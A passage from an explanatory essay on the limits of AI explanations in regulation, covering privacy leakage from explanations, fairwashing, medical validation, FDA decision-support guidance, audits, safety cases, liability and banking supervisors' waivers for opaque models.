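Explanations can harm the people in the training data by leaking private information about them. A model often fits the records it trained on more closely than new ones, and an explanation can reveal this difference. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick found that explanations computed from a network's gradients, which measure how small input changes affect the output, can reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model trained only on patients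 with a certain disease, knowing that a person's record was included also reveals their diagnosis.

Explanations that cite past cases can leak even more. An examiner can easily check the weighted average of past borrowers, but showing it to the refused applicant would disclose other customers' finances. The bank can safely give the applicant a counterfactual instead and show the cases to the examiner in confidence.

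### What compliance costs

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that complying would cost the provider of a typical high-risk system €6,000 to €7,000, about 4 per cent of an assumed price of €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight would cost the deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These estimates cover all the proposed duties, not just explanation, and legislators later changed the text. Much of the provider's cost is fixed regardless of how many systems it sells, so the burden is greater for small companies.

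Readable models can also take more time and skill to build. Billa and colleagues ran 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the simplest models took much longer to train. Rudin says many organisations have no analysts who know how to build such models. She considers the extra work small compared with the harm of a flawed decision about someone's liberty. That argument is convincing for courts, but less so for a small lender that already has a satisfactory logistic regression.

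### Explanations chosen to look fair

A company can choose an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair, even without rigging the model to produce misleading LIME or SHAP explanations. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fairwashing* (2019). Their program searches for short lists of rules that reproduce nearly all of an opaque model's decisions, and picks one that looks fairer than the model.

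Suppose a bank's model refuses 40 of 100 minority applicants and 20 of 100 others. The bank publishes a simple list of rules to explain the model. The list would approve five of the refused minority applicants and refuse five of the other applicants whom the model approved. It agrees with the model in 190 of 200 cases, so the bank can call it 95 per cent faithful. But under the published rules, the refusal rates are 35 and 25 per cent, so the gap appears to be 10 points instead of 20. Anyone who counts the bank's actual refusals in each group can find the true gap without an explanation.

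*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) makes a broader version of this criticism. It distinguishes disclosure, in which outsiders see the documents themselves, from communication, in which the holder of a secret only describes what it keeps hidden. An explanation from the provider is communication, and outsiders often can't check it. Once lawmakers accept such explanations as transparency, disclosure seems unnecessary and companies can keep their secrets.

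The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what people lose without disclosure. A tax authority's algorithm disproportionately flagged parents with a migration background for suspected fraud, and wrongly accused families went bankrupt or lost their children to foster care. When parents challenged the system, officials told them they couldn't access its inputs. Some officials reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". The parents needed the data and someone with the power to correct the decision, so a more fluent explanation wouldn't have helped them much.

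Busuioc and colleagues analysed the draft AI Act. The final Act answers part of their criticism by giving authorities a detailed technical file, but journalists and affected people still can't read it. Busuioc and colleagues accept that disclosure has limits too, because somebody has to examine the documents and act on them. A provider's explanation can help that person find the right page, but they shouldn't accept it in place of the documents.

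### Medicine: tested systems and reviewable advice

Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials show they work. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam apply this reasoning to AI in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient, partly because the doctor has to guess what a highlighted area of an image means. They would rely on thorough validation across different groups of patients and keep explanations mainly for developers and auditors looking for faults.

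A study of a widely used American warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, supports their emphasis on testing. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues checked the system's alerts against hospital records in Michigan. The developer had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong's team measured 0.63 (0.5 is no better than chance). The system missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. A list of the features behind each alert would not have revealed these patients, because the system issued no alerts for them.

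The same study shows the main weakness of validation, since the developer had tested the system too. Grote (2023) points out that claims about a learned model's performance transfer to new settings much less reliably than the results of randomised drug trials. Hospitals differ in their equipment, patients and record-keeping, so each needs local tests and has to repeat them when its practices change.

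A 2016 American statute excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, so the software doesn't need the FDA's authorisation. Among the conditions it must meet, quoted in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and so do not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify.

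The exemption substitutes a clinician's review for the regulator's, although experiments show that clinicians often accept wrong advice even when they can see the reasons for it. But developers can explain the "basis" for the advice without explaining the model's computation. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that they state the intended use, patient group and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. Much of this is the validation evidence that Ghassemi and her co-authors want, but a busy clinician has to evaluate it instead of the FDA.

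The FDA revised its interpretation in January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software*. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the main change is that the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Offering several options wouldn't necessarily be safer, since radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial followed wrong advice far more often when they saw a list of five diagnoses.

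The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to cut regulation and promote AI innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the text doesn't specifically mention AI and that the FDA issued it without asking for public comment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that many existing policies remain. A developer can therefore still avoid premarket review partly by making its software's advice reviewable by clinicians, without having to show that their review catches errors.

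### Tests, audits, safety cases, logs and liability

Outcome testing compares a system's decisions with their results, or across groups. It can reveal discrimination that a bank's explanations conceal, but it needs many cases. If the bank approves 70 of 100 men and 62 of 100 women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly a quarter of the time even if the bank treated both groups alike. With 2,000 of each and the same approval rates, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and good average results don't help an applicant whose own file contains an error.

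An outside auditor with access to the data and the model can test claims that the company would prefer not to test. New York City requires annual bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. Employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers their tools that outsiders can't tell which of the others broke it. Even a good audit evaluates the system as a whole, so a rejected job applicant still needs someone to reconsider the decision.

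A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the software agent, the company might claim that no payment can leave without passing the security check. It would support this claim with the agent's permissions, repeated test payments and a record of how quickly staff can stop the agent. A safety case covers what could happen in future, whereas an explanation of one edit covers only that edit.

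People can also write a safety case to justify a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. Someone outside the company therefore needs to look for flaws in the argument. A customer who loses money has no part in this process and usually never sees the safety case.

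Logs can show what a system did even when its own explanation is false, and the Dutch parents needed such a record. But a log doesn't show whether a decision was justified. Someone who complains about a decision also needs a right of access or a court order to use the log, because it normally belongs to the organisation they are complaining about.

Strict liability makes a company pay for certain kinds of harm without proof that it was careless, which gives it a reason to find dangers that no regulator has thought of. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link if the claimant shows that it is likely, so the claimant doesn't have to explain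 how the model works.

The refused applicant can't claim compensation under this directive, because it doesn't count discrimination or purely financial loss as damage. The company whose agent sent payments without a security check can't either, because the directive compensates only individuals. Both would need another legal basis for a claim. Even if the applicant received compensation, it wouldn't show them what was wrong with the file, so the bank could pay for one mistake and repeat it with the next application.

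### Waivers for opaque models that perform better

In their 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues combine several of these substitutes. They start from the problem that, under existing guidance, banks face more demand for explanation when they are least able to provide it. Supervisors expect stricter checks for riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain tends to count as riskier.

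They would first make developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under varied conditions, much like Rudin's weaker proposal. A model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard could then get a waiver if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". In return, the bank would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs and strengthen human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers could stop the model in extreme conditions, and the bank would have to be ready to withdraw a high-impact model quickly.

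They suggest limiting the use of opaque models for calculating bank capital requirements to certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter output floor. Under the present Basel rules, a bank's own models can't bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard method. Suppose the standard method requires €100 million of capital and a bank's neural network produces a figure of €60 million. The present floor would raise the requirement to €72.5 million, and a floor of 85 per cent would raise it to €85 million. If the network has underestimated the risk, the floor limits the capital shortfall even though nobody has found the error.

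The paper gives no figure for "significantly better" or for the largest acceptable explainability gap. Supervisors would have to set both limits, and the paper warns that their staff will need more expertise even to assess readable models. Supervisors could also face pressure to grant many waivers, now that tabular foundation models score highest on the benchmarks. A cautious alternative, which the paper takes from the international body for insurance supervisors, is to use complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. The bank could then keep its logistic regression for decisions and investigate the applicants whom the two models rate differently.

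Most of these safeguards protect the bank and its depositors. The capital floor doesn't help an applicant the model wrongly refuses, and a waiver from the bank's supervisor wouldn't release the bank from its duties under the GDPR or consumer credit law. The bank would still have to tell the applicant what counted against them, even if its supervisor had accepted that nobody could fully explain the model.
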